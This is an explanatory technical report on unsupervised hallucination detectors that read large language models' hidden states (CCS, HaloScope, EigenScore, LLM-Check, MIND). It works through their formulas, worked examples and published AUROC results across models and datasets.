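# Detecting hallucinations in large language models from their hidden states: why unsupervised methods vary across models and datasets

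## What is a hallucination detector that reads hidden states?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Such models sometimes write false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program, usually much smaller, that scores how likely each answer is to be false. Some detectors use the text of the answer or the probabilities the model gave to its words. Others use hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it produces each word.

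### Two senses of "hallucination"

A hallucination can be either a factual error or a claim that isn't supported by a source, such as an article the user has pasted in. A model makes a factual error if it says the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but if it isn't in the source text, the answer is still an unsupported claim, and a detector that responds to falsehood can't be expected to flag it.

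Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace the source-based sense to early work on text generation and the broader meanings to the rise of large language models. They also audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so many of the papers' definitions don't distinguish a false answer stated flatly from a hedged one such as "I'm not sure, but maybe Jeddah". Most work on hidden states uses the factual sense, because it tests models on short questions with known answers.

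### One question inside a model

Take the question "What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?" and a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, whose dimensions *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists. Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000. A token covers just under four characters of English on average, so this question comes to eight or nine of them. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers in turn. A layer is a block of computation that adjusts every token's vector by adding to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step as a sum:

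$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward term then processes only the information at the current token's position. The result, $h_\ell$, is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$. Many papers call it an embedding or an activation.

A token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last token is the only one whose vector can hold information from the whole question. The model makes its prediction from that vector. It takes the last token's hidden state after the final layer, $h_L$, rescales it (the $\text{LN}$ below), and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the resulting 128,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

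$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

Suppose the model assigns "Jeddah" a probability of 0.5 and "Riyadh" 0.4, treating each name as one token. If the software always takes the most probable token, it picks "Jeddah". It then adds that token to the text and runs the layers again to get the next one, repeating this until the answer ends.

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) introduced a widely compared unsupervised detector. It runs the question and the answer through the language model together and takes the hidden state of the final token at one chosen layer. This vector, called the last-token embedding, contains 4,096 numbers for the Llama model above. The detector has to turn them into a single score.

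Researchers do not agree on which hidden states to read. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers in mixed Hindi and English, compares the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with the one at the last token of the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 detectors, averages the hidden states over all the answer's tokens at each of four layers.

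### Why look inside the model?

Checking an answer against a trusted reference works when a reference exists, but people mostly ask questions because they don't have the answer. Some detectors look facts up, but Alansari and Luqman describe them as extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside sources.

The model's own probabilities require no extra computation, but they are an unreliable measure of truth because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), the model OPT-6.7b assigned "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times as high as that of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

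Another approach asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. This detects inconsistent answers but misses a mistake that the model repeats every time. It is also slow. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this type, needed ten extra runs of the model for every prompt. Collecting hidden states took one pass over the prompt and answer, about 10 milliseconds per prompt once the model was loaded.

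A fast detector is useful only if hidden states carry information about truth. Azaria and Mitchell argued that they should. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people once believed this, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", a likely continuation is about the other planets. To predict both continuations well, a model needs some internal information about which sentence was false. It may still write false sentences, because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once a sentence begins "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 wrongly completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system".

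To test the idea, they built SAPLMA, a small neural network that takes a hidden state and outputs the probability that the statement is true. They assembled 6,084 short sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, ran each one through a language model and recorded the hidden state at the final word. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising which cities lie in which countries. Its average accuracy was 71% with hidden states from OPT-6.7b and 83% with those from LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT-6.7b itself was 54% accurate when given a few labelled sentences and asked directly whether another was true.

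The result was early evidence that hidden states contain something that predicts truth, but accuracy varied by topic and the best layer varied by model. With LLaMA2-7b, accuracy was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. The best layer was the 16th of 32 for LLaMA2-7b and the 20th for OPT-6.7b. A classifier can also succeed by detecting something that usually goes with truth, rather than truth itself.

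### Three kinds of detector

Output-based detectors use the probabilities of the answer's tokens (perplexity), the spread of meanings across repeated answers (semantic entropy), or the model's stated confidence instead of hidden states. The ones that need only text work on a commercial model behind a web interface, where outsiders cannot access the hidden states.

Supervised probes are small classifiers that learn from hidden states with true/false labels. SAPLMA is one, and many are simpler. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the formula for a linear probe:

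$$\hat{p}(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(w^\top u)$$

Here $u$ is one hidden state and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the function $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ until the labelled false answers score high and the true ones low. Such probes typically beat unsupervised methods on the kind of data they trained on, according to the review in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), but the labels can be expensive. Du and colleagues add that labelling has to continue indefinitely because models and their outputs keep changing.

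Unsupervised detectors read the same vectors but build their score without true/false labels, so they need another way to identify which pattern in 4,096 numbers to look for. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction along which "Yes" and "No" to the same question come out as opposites. HaloScope looks for the directions along which a large set of unlabelled answers varies most. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of repeated answers scatter. It is a borderline case because it reads hidden states but also needs repeated samples, and *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) groups it with the methods that check answers for consistency.

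Some methods described as "unsupervised" also use labels. CCS trains without them, but its training determines only that two answers are opposites, not which one is true. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels, though they describe a way to choose without labels in principle. HaloScope trains on pseudo-labels, which the method generates itself, but Du and colleagues set aside 100 labelled question–answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off between suspected true and suspected false. The detector that Park and colleagues propose explicitly uses labels, but it trains on only 32 labelled answers for one of its datasets and has a validation set the same size as HaloScope's, so the two methods are closer in their use of labels than the terminology suggests.

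### Scoring a detector

Detectors score answers on different scales, so researchers compare them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers report it as a percentage.

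It is easy to compute by hand. The sentences below come from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, but the two detectors and their suspicion scores are invented.

| Sentence | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34 | False | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ice sinks in water due to its higher density | False | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Indium is in the Lanthanide group | False | 0.4 | 0.2 |
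| Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | True | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language | True | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1 | True | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Three false and three true sentences make nine pairs. With detector A, the false sentence at 0.9 outranks all three true ones. The false sentences at 0.6 and 0.4 each outrank two, losing only to Oranjestad at 0.7. That is 7 correct pairs out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78. With detector B, each false sentence outranks only the true sentence at 0.1, so 3 pairs out of 9 are correct and the AUROC is 0.33. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

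A score below 0.5 means that the ranking runs backwards. Reversing detector B's ranking would give 6 correct pairs out of 9, or 0.67, but knowing to reverse it requires some labelled answers. Du and colleagues measured a real detector, EigenScore, at 0.42 with OPT-6.7b on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. They tested on a quarter of those questions, about 200, so some of the shortfall could be noise.

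AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false answers in the test, and it requires no cut-off between "flag" and "pass". But anyone who deploys a detector must choose a cut-off, and a good AUROC does not help them choose it.

### Supplied answers and live answers

In a teacher-forced test, the model reads answer text that the dataset supplies, while in a live-generation test it writes its own answer, which a person or a program then judges. Azaria and Mitchell ran both kinds of test with OPT-6.7b. In the teacher-forced test, the model read dataset sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and SAPLMA scored the resulting hidden states. In the live test, they gave the model a true statement, let it write the next one, and asked three people to fact-check the results. This yielded 245 statements, a little under half of them true.

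SAPLMA did worse on the live statements, with accuracy between 56% and 64% depending on the layer and an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76. The 28th layer now gave better accuracy than the 20th. Part of the problem was a lenient threshold, which led SAPLMA to label about 70% of the statements as true. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to set a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest reached 71% at the best layer. They also suspected that live statements are more ambiguous than dataset sentences. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though it is true in winter.

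The term "teacher-forced" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use it only for datasets that put a correct and a false answer together in the prompt. This design is narrower and riskier, because the wording alone can reveal the label. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, a "teacher-forced" pass means running the model's own finished answer back through the model to collect its hidden states. A test on that answer still counts as live generation because the model wrote it.

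Live tests use the reference answer only to mark the model's answer. Du and colleagues count an answer as true when a program rates its similarity to the reference above 0.5, and Park and colleagues do the same. After comparing eleven earlier detectors on two models and four question sets, Park and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods often perform inconsistently across models and datasets because the models' representations "are not inherently aligned with the hallucination detection task", and that this makes the methods less reliable for safety-critical use. This report examines whether the results vary that much and whether misaligned representations are the reason.

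## How do the unsupervised detectors work?

Unsupervised detectors are not given labels showing which answers are false, so each one relies on an assumption about how the model's hidden states differ between true and false answers. If the assumption is wrong, the detector still produces scores, and discovering that they mean little usually requires labelled answers.

The five methods below make five different assumptions, and most of them also use labels somewhere in their set-up.

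### Contrast-consistent search

CCS relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. If some direction in hidden-state space tracks truth, the two answers should fall at opposite ends of it. Burns and colleagues argue that few other features of a text are likely to behave this way, which would make it possible to find this direction without labels.

The inputs are yes-no questions with no answers attached. For each question, software writes two completions, $x_i^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x_i^-$ ending in "No". Other opposites work too, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for a film review. The language model reads both texts without having to answer the question itself, and the software records the hidden state of the last token in each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

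The two hidden states in a pair differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. Only the second difference matters here. CCS removes the first by averaging all the "Yes" vectors, averaging all the "No" vectors, and subtracting each average from its own group:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+ \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

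Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, a step they describe as inessential. They then fit a linear probe like the one in the previous section, with a list of weights $\theta$ and an offset $b$:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The output is meant to be the probability that the text $x$ is true. Supervised training would adjust $\theta$ until these probabilities matched the labels. CCS adjusts it until the probabilities fit with one another. The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, so the first part of the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) penalises any departure from that:

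$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by giving every text a probability of 0.5. The second part of the loss rules that out by penalising the smaller probability in each pair:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The second part wouldn't work alone either, since a probe could then give every text a probability of 0. CCS adds the two parts and averages the sum over all the pairs.

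Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden state contained only two numbers, one that depends on the final word and one that depends on whether the text is true.

| Text | True? | Hidden state | After subtraction | $p$ with $\theta = (0, 2)$ | $p$ with $\theta = (0, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Riyadh the capital of Saudi Arabia? Yes | True | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Is Riyadh the capital of Saudi Arabia? No | False | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
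| Is Jeddah the capital of Saudi Arabia? Yes | False | (5, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Is Jeddah the capital of Saudi Arabia? No | True | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The "Yes" vectors average (5, 0) and the "No" vectors average (−5, 0), so subtracting these averages turns the first number in every vector into 0. Without that step, a probe with $\theta = (1, 0)$ would give every "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and every "No" 0.01. Its loss would be close to zero even though it had only learned to recognise a word. After subtraction, the same probe gives 0.5 to everything, for a loss of 0.25. The probe with $\theta = (0, 2)$ has a lower loss. Its probabilities add up to 1 in each pair, so its loss is 0.12 squared, or about 0.014.

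The last column shows why CCS cannot say which end of its direction is "true". The probe with $\theta = (0, -2)$ has exactly the same loss of 0.014, because both parts of the loss stay the same when the two probabilities in a pair change places. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]$$

For the Riyadh question, this is 0.88 with one probe and 0.12 with the other. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, but that run could produce either probe.

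The published evaluations keep the better of the two readings described earlier, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. Each test set had about 400 questions (fewer for one dataset). At that size, a direction unrelated to truth would average roughly 52% under this rule. This increase is small, but it matters when a result is close to chance.

Burns and colleagues use combined statements to find the sign, meaning which end is "true", without labels. If CCS puts "Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia" at one end and "Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia" at the other, one of the two must be false. The combined statement "Riyadh is the capital and Jeddah is the capital" is therefore also false, and the end where CCS puts it is the false end. This works only if the model can handle such combinations.

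Burns and colleagues also needed labels to balance their datasets so that each of the two answers was right equally often. This balance helps the subtraction step. If "Yes" were right every time, the "Yes" average in the example would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would leave (0, 0), which removes the information about truth along with the information about the word. The averages also have to come from a batch of similar questions. When Burns and colleagues moved a probe from one dataset to another, they normalised the hidden states of each dataset separately.

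"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced CCS, says the method also requires that a supervised probe could succeed on the same hidden states. The model must therefore be able to judge whether the text is true and must actually do so while reading it. The paper adds that it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

Most hallucination detection deals with free-form answers, which don't come in pairs. When Du and colleagues used CCS as a baseline for HaloScope, they trained one version on human-written answers and another on the language model's own answers. The second did better in most of their tests.

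Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method related to CCS. They subtracted the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector for each question, found the line along which these differences varied most, and split the questions at zero on that line. This method needs no loss function or training, yet its average accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of CCS. This suggests that truth is often one of the largest sources of variation once the data are in contrast pairs. HaloScope uses a similar idea without contrast pairs.

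### HaloScope

HaloScope works on a collection of questions and the answers a model has already given to them, such as the traffic of a chat service, with no record of which answers were right. Du and colleagues describe such a collection as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{true}} + \pi\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{hal}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the unknown share of false answers, which is expected to be small or moderate in practice. If most answers are true, the average embedding lies among the embeddings of true answers. The method assumes that false answers lie further from that average.

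The first step is to take the last-token embedding $f_i$ of each of the $N$ question–answer pairs and subtract the average of them all. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, then finds the directions along which the centred vectors spread out most. The first direction, $v_1$, is the one that makes the total squared distance from the centre, measured along it, as large as possible:

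$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle f_i, v\rangle^2$$

The term $\langle f_i, v\rangle$ is the position of answer $i$ along the direction $v$. The second direction, $v_2$, has the most remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a singular value $s_j$, which is larger when the spread is larger. HaloScope scores an answer by its squared positions along the top $k$ directions, with more weight on the directions of greater spread:

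$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j\,\langle f_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

Suppose five answers have positions 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 along a single direction. The average is 4, so their centred positions are −3, −2, −2, −1 and 8, and their squares are 9, 4, 4, 1 and 64. (With one direction, $s_1$ multiplies every score by the same amount and can be left out.) A threshold of 20 separates the fifth answer from the others, so HaloScope flags it as false. That is correct if the fifth answer is the only false one, but HaloScope would also flag it if it were the only true one, because the calculation doesn't depend on which answers are true.

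Squaring makes both ends of a direction count as suspicious, so HaloScope doesn't have to determine which end means true, as CCS does. Instead, it assumes that unusual answers are false. Park and colleagues argue that representations are not aligned with the task. This would be correct for HaloScope if the directions along which answers' representations vary most had little to do with whether the answers were true.

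HaloScope uses the scores $\zeta_i$ to train its detector. It gives answers that score above a threshold $T$ the pseudo-label "false" and the rest "true", then trains a small neural network on the embeddings to tell the two groups apart. The network has one intermediate layer of 1,024 units, and its output is the final score for a new answer. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, this final score beat direct use of $\zeta$ on all four of Du and colleagues' datasets. Training can average out random errors in the pseudo-labels, but if the threshold mislabels a whole type of true answer as false, the network will learn that mistake.

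Du and colleagues use the 100 labelled question–answer pairs mentioned earlier to choose the layer, the number of directions $k$ and the threshold $T$. On TruthfulQA the unlabelled collection has 512 answers, so there is about one labelled answer for every five unlabelled ones. For a 32-layer model with $k$ from 1 to 10, the range they examined, there are 320 combinations of layer and $k$, even before the threshold is chosen. An AUROC measured on 100 answers can easily be off by 0.05 through chance, so the selection is rough. The method still depends on these labels, because without them it would have no way to tell a useful direction from a useless one.

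A hidden state passes through several stages inside each layer, and Du and colleagues also compared three places to read it. The output of the whole layer gave the best AUROC with LLaMA-2. With OPT-6.7b, the output of the feed-forward part was best and raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.69 to 0.73. Their main results use the better place for each model family. The best AUROCs in this comparison are identical to those in the main results, which suggests that they chose the place using the test questions rather than the 100 pairs.

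### EigenScore

EigenScore is a consistency check, so it assumes that a model's answers vary when the model is guessing. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how well the answers agree in their hidden states instead of their text, on the theory that hidden states retain more of the meaning.

In one of their examples, they asked LLaMA-7B who the United States won its independence from, and its answers included "britain", "great britain" and "england". The answers shared too few words, so a measure of word overlap wrongly flagged them as a hallucination. Their hidden states were close together, so EigenScore correctly did not flag them.

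To compute the score, Chen and colleagues sample $K = 10$ answers with some randomness in the choice of tokens. For each answer they take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. The ten vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows, where $d$ is the length of a hidden state, and the next step is a small table of how similar each answer is to every other:

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d\, Z$$

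$J_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own entries. The result $\Sigma$ has ten rows and ten columns, and Chen and colleagues call it a covariance matrix. Its ten eigenvalues describe how many independent directions the answers occupy. If all ten answers are the same, there is one large eigenvalue and the other nine are zero. As the answers spread out, more of the eigenvalues become sizeable. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

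$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after adding the constant $\alpha = 0.001$, which keeps the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. A higher score means the embeddings are more scattered, which the method treats as a sign of possible hallucination. Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the formula: if the embeddings followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a log-determinant of this kind would also measure their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, up to constants.

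In one published example, LLaMA-7B was asked where the body best absorbs iron, and its answers included "in the liver", "small intestine" and "fat". Seven of the ten eigenvalues were above the floor of 0.001, ranging from 0.02 to 3.72, and the average of the ten base-10 logarithms is −1.40. This is above Chen and colleagues' threshold of −1.74 for these examples, so the detector flagged the answer. The reference answer was "in the duodenum", the first part of the small intestine, so the model's main answer, "in the small intestine", was wrong only by a strict standard.

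Asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, the model answered "the detroit red wings" every time. The right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.24 and the other nine were 0.001, which gives

$$E = \frac{\log_{10} 5.24 + 9 \times \log_{10} 0.001}{10} = \frac{0.72 - 27}{10} = -2.63$$

The model also gave the same answer every time when asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called. That answer, "electors", is correct, but it also scored −2.63, so no threshold on the score could separate the two cases.

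The score misses a mistake when all of the model's answers repeat it, so Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by changing how the model generates its answers. They had noticed that some entries of the hidden states near the end of the model take extreme values, and that false answers the model repeated tended to come with many of these values. Their method, feature clipping, keeps a running record of the hidden states of 3,000 tokens. For each entry, it sets limits at the top and bottom 0.2% of past values and moves anything more extreme back to those limits. This is meant to make the model less confident, so that its wrong answers vary and the score can detect them. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points across the consistency and uncertainty measures they tried it on.

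EigenScore also reflects the question more than any one answer to it. When asked who said "have you no sense of decency", the model correctly named Joseph Welch in five of its ten samples, Joseph McCarthy in four, and "joe stalin" in one. The score was −1.85, just under the threshold, so the question passed, and someone who had received the Stalin answer would have seen the same score.

The method needs fewer labels than HaloScope. Its formula has no trained parts, and Chen and colleagues set the layer by rule at half the model's depth, though they also report a comparison on labelled answers in which layers near the middle performed better. A yes-or-no verdict does require labels, because the threshold of −1.74 is the value that best balanced catching false answers and passing true ones on labelled data.

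### LLM-Check's hidden score

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) avoids the repeated sampling by applying similar arithmetic to a single answer, comparing the tokens within it instead of comparing ten answers.

The model reads the prompt and the answer together, $m$ tokens in all. At a chosen layer, the software collects the hidden state of every token as the columns of a matrix $H$, and computes the hidden score:

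$$\text{Hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log s_i$$

The $s_i$ are now the singular values of $H$. Dividing by $m$ keeps long answers from getting extreme scores just because they are long. The detector labels an answer a hallucination if its score is above the threshold.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) interpret the score geometrically in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* The determinant reflects the volume of the box-like shape that the token vectors span. If a text has two tokens whose vectors both have length 1 and point at right angles, they span a square, the determinant is 1 and the score is 0. If the angle is only 30 degrees, the shape is thinner, the determinant is 0.25 and the score is −0.69 (with natural logarithms). A high score therefore means that the token vectors point in very different directions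 or that they are long. Doubling the length of every vector would add 1.39 to the score.

Sriramanan and colleagues argue that true and false answers should differ in the hidden states, but their argument doesn't establish that false answers should span a larger volume. They reason that a model which gives a false answer will often give the true one on another attempt, so it must have some of the relevant knowledge. They infer that false content should leave a trace in the hidden states when the model processes it. The larger volume of false answers is an observation, and it has exceptions. When Yeats and colleagues built faulty responses by repeating an answer several times with inconsistent numbers, the hidden score fell below that of correct responses, and its AUROC was close to 0.

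The calculation also includes the prompt's tokens. In the Saudi Arabia example, the question is eight or nine tokens long and the answer only one or two, so most of the vectors that determine the score come from the question. Two answers may therefore get different scores only because their questions differ.

Sriramanan and colleagues also proposed a companion measure, the attention score, which uses attention weights instead of hidden states and so is not strictly a hidden-state method. It averages the logarithm of the attention weight each token gives to itself. It is faster to compute and detected more hallucinations on most of their data. Both scores can also be computed with a substitute model. If the answer came from GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public, a researcher can run the text through Llama 2 and compute the scores from that model's hidden states or attention weights. The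 scores then depend on what Llama 2 has learned about the subject, which may differ from what GPT-4 has learned.

Neither score involves training, which Sriramanan and colleagues present as an advantage over supervised probes. But according to their appendix, the reported results are the best over all the layers, and finding the best layer requires labels. Yeats and colleagues also report results from the best layer. Choosing the layer this way probably raises the reported results less for the hidden score than for the attention score, because the hidden score changed little from layer to layer in Sriramanan and colleagues' main test. They recommend a layer near the 20th for a 32-layer model. They also found that as few as five pairs of true and false examples were enough to give a fair idea of which layers would work well on the whole dataset. A user with no labels could use the recommended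 layer, but would probably get somewhat worse results than those published.

*D-Score* (2026) also scores a single answer using one pass through the model and no trained classifier, but its score depends on the ratios between the largest singular value and the others. Doubling the length of every vector leaves these ratios unchanged, so scores of this kind depend on the shape of the hidden states and not on their overall size.

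### MIND

The last method trains a classifier, as HaloScope does, but gets its pseudo-labels from text outside the model. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, build them from Wikipedia in a few steps:

1. Take a Wikipedia article and pick a random named entity, such as a person or a place, somewhere after the first sentence. It must not be the first word of its own sentence.
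2. Cut the article off just before that entity.
3. Have the language model continue the text, and keep the continuation up to the end of its first sentence.
4. Compare the continuation with the original article.

The comparison produces the label $y$:

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (not a hallucination)} & \text{if the continuation begins with the original entity}\\ 1 \text{ (hallucination)} & \text{if the original entity appears nowhere in it}\end{cases}$$

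A continuation that mentions the entity later on fits neither rule and gets no label.

Suppose an article about Marie Curie contains the words "She was born in Warsaw", and the software cuts it before "Warsaw". If the model continues with "Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire", the label is 0. If it continues with "Paris", the label is 1. The label is also 1 if it continues with "1867 to a family of teachers", which is true but doesn't mention Warsaw. MIND's labels therefore record whether the model continued as Wikipedia did. The method assumes that hidden states look similar when a model departs from Wikipedia and when it makes a factual error in ordinary use.

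The classifier is a four-layer neural network that reads one vector, the hidden state of the last token after the final layer. With the network's output written as $p$, training minimises the usual loss for two-way classification:

$$L = -\left[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Su and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but minimising that version would reward wrong answers. To decide which vector to use, they compared seven options on 5,000 automatically labelled samples from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. The last token's vector at the final layer gave 71% accuracy, and the best option, which mixed in an average over all the tokens, gave 72%. The task is noisy, since even the best classifier disagreed more than a quarter of the time with the kind of label it was trained on.

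Once trained, the classifier took about 0.05 seconds per response for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, compared with 1.5 seconds for the model to generate the response. But the classifier needs new training data for every language model. Su and colleagues tested this by training a detector for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on text that OPT had generated and LLaMA had only processed as input. The correlation between the detector's scores and human judgements of individual sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

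Whether MIND counts as unsupervised depends on the definition. Su and colleagues call it unsupervised because nobody marks answers as true or false for training. But its labels come from a trusted reference text, which neither CCS nor EigenScore uses, so MIND is closer to a supervised probe with noisy labels that are easy to produce. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of task, found the Wikipedia procedure too closely tied to its original setting. It instead trains the MIND network on answers with real correct/hallucination labels and adds the average hidden state over the answer as a second input. Its "MIND" results are therefore for a supervised probe, a different method from the one behind Su and colleagues' own figures.

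### The five methods side by side

The table lists what each method needs when in use and where it uses labels. "Answers needed" is the number of answers per question. It excludes the unlabelled collections that CCS and HaloScope need beforehand and the continuations that MIND trains on.

| Method | Answers needed | Assumption about false answers | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Two supplied completions, "Yes" and "No" | A false answer falls at the opposite end of one direction from its true counterpart | To decide which end is true, and to balance the questions in the published tests |
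| HaloScope | One | False answers are a minority and lie far from the average answer | 100 labelled pairs to set the layer, the number of directions and the threshold; AUROC results to choose where in the layer to read |
| EigenScore | Ten | False answers change from one attempt to the next | To set a threshold for yes-or-no verdicts |
| LLM-Check hidden score | One | The token vectors of a false answer span a larger volume | To pick the best layer for the published results |
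| MIND | One | Factual errors resemble departures from Wikipedia's text | No human labels in training; Wikipedia supplies automatic ones |

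## How much do their results vary between models and datasets?

Park and colleagues based their claim about inconsistent performance on one table of results. They ran eleven existing detectors on answers that two models, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8b and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7b, each wrote to four sets of questions. TruthfulQA has the 817 misconception questions described earlier, TriviaQA has 9,960 questions from trivia websites, SciQ has 1,000 science questions and NQ Open has 3,610 general-knowledge questions. A program called BLEURT marked the answers by their similarity to reference answers. They tested on a quarter of each set, or 250 answers for SciQ and 2,490 for TriviaQA.

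The table gives their AUROC scores for three unsupervised hidden-state detectors, for perplexity (which uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens) and for the supervised probe SAPLMA. The scores are percentages, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Model | CCS | HaloScope | EigenScore | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA | 66.4 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 71.4 | 78.2 |
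| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 67.9 | 81.3 | 53.7 | 65.1 | 81.7 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA | 60.1 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 53.0 | 73.4 | 61.3 | 50.2 | 82.0 |
| SciQ | LLaMA | 77.1 | 76.1 | 59.6 | 52.6 | 77.3 |
| SciQ | Qwen | 51.9 | 76.6 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 81.5 |
| NQ Open | LLaMA | 62.6 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 62.8 |
| NQ Open | Qwen | 51.2 | 65.7 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 67.9 |

CCS varies the most when the model changes. On SciQ it scored 77.1 with LLaMA, almost as high as the supervised probe, and 51.9 with Qwen, which is close to guessing. Averaged over the four datasets, switching models changed the CCS score by 11 points and the HaloScope and SAPLMA scores by about 4 points each.

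Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A standard formula puts the margin of error for an AUROC of 70 at about 7 points either way with 200 test answers, half of them false. For the TriviaQA test set, the margin is about 2 points. The 25-point drop in CCS is far too large to be due to chance, but HaloScope's 10.7-point difference on TruthfulQA is only just larger than chance could produce.

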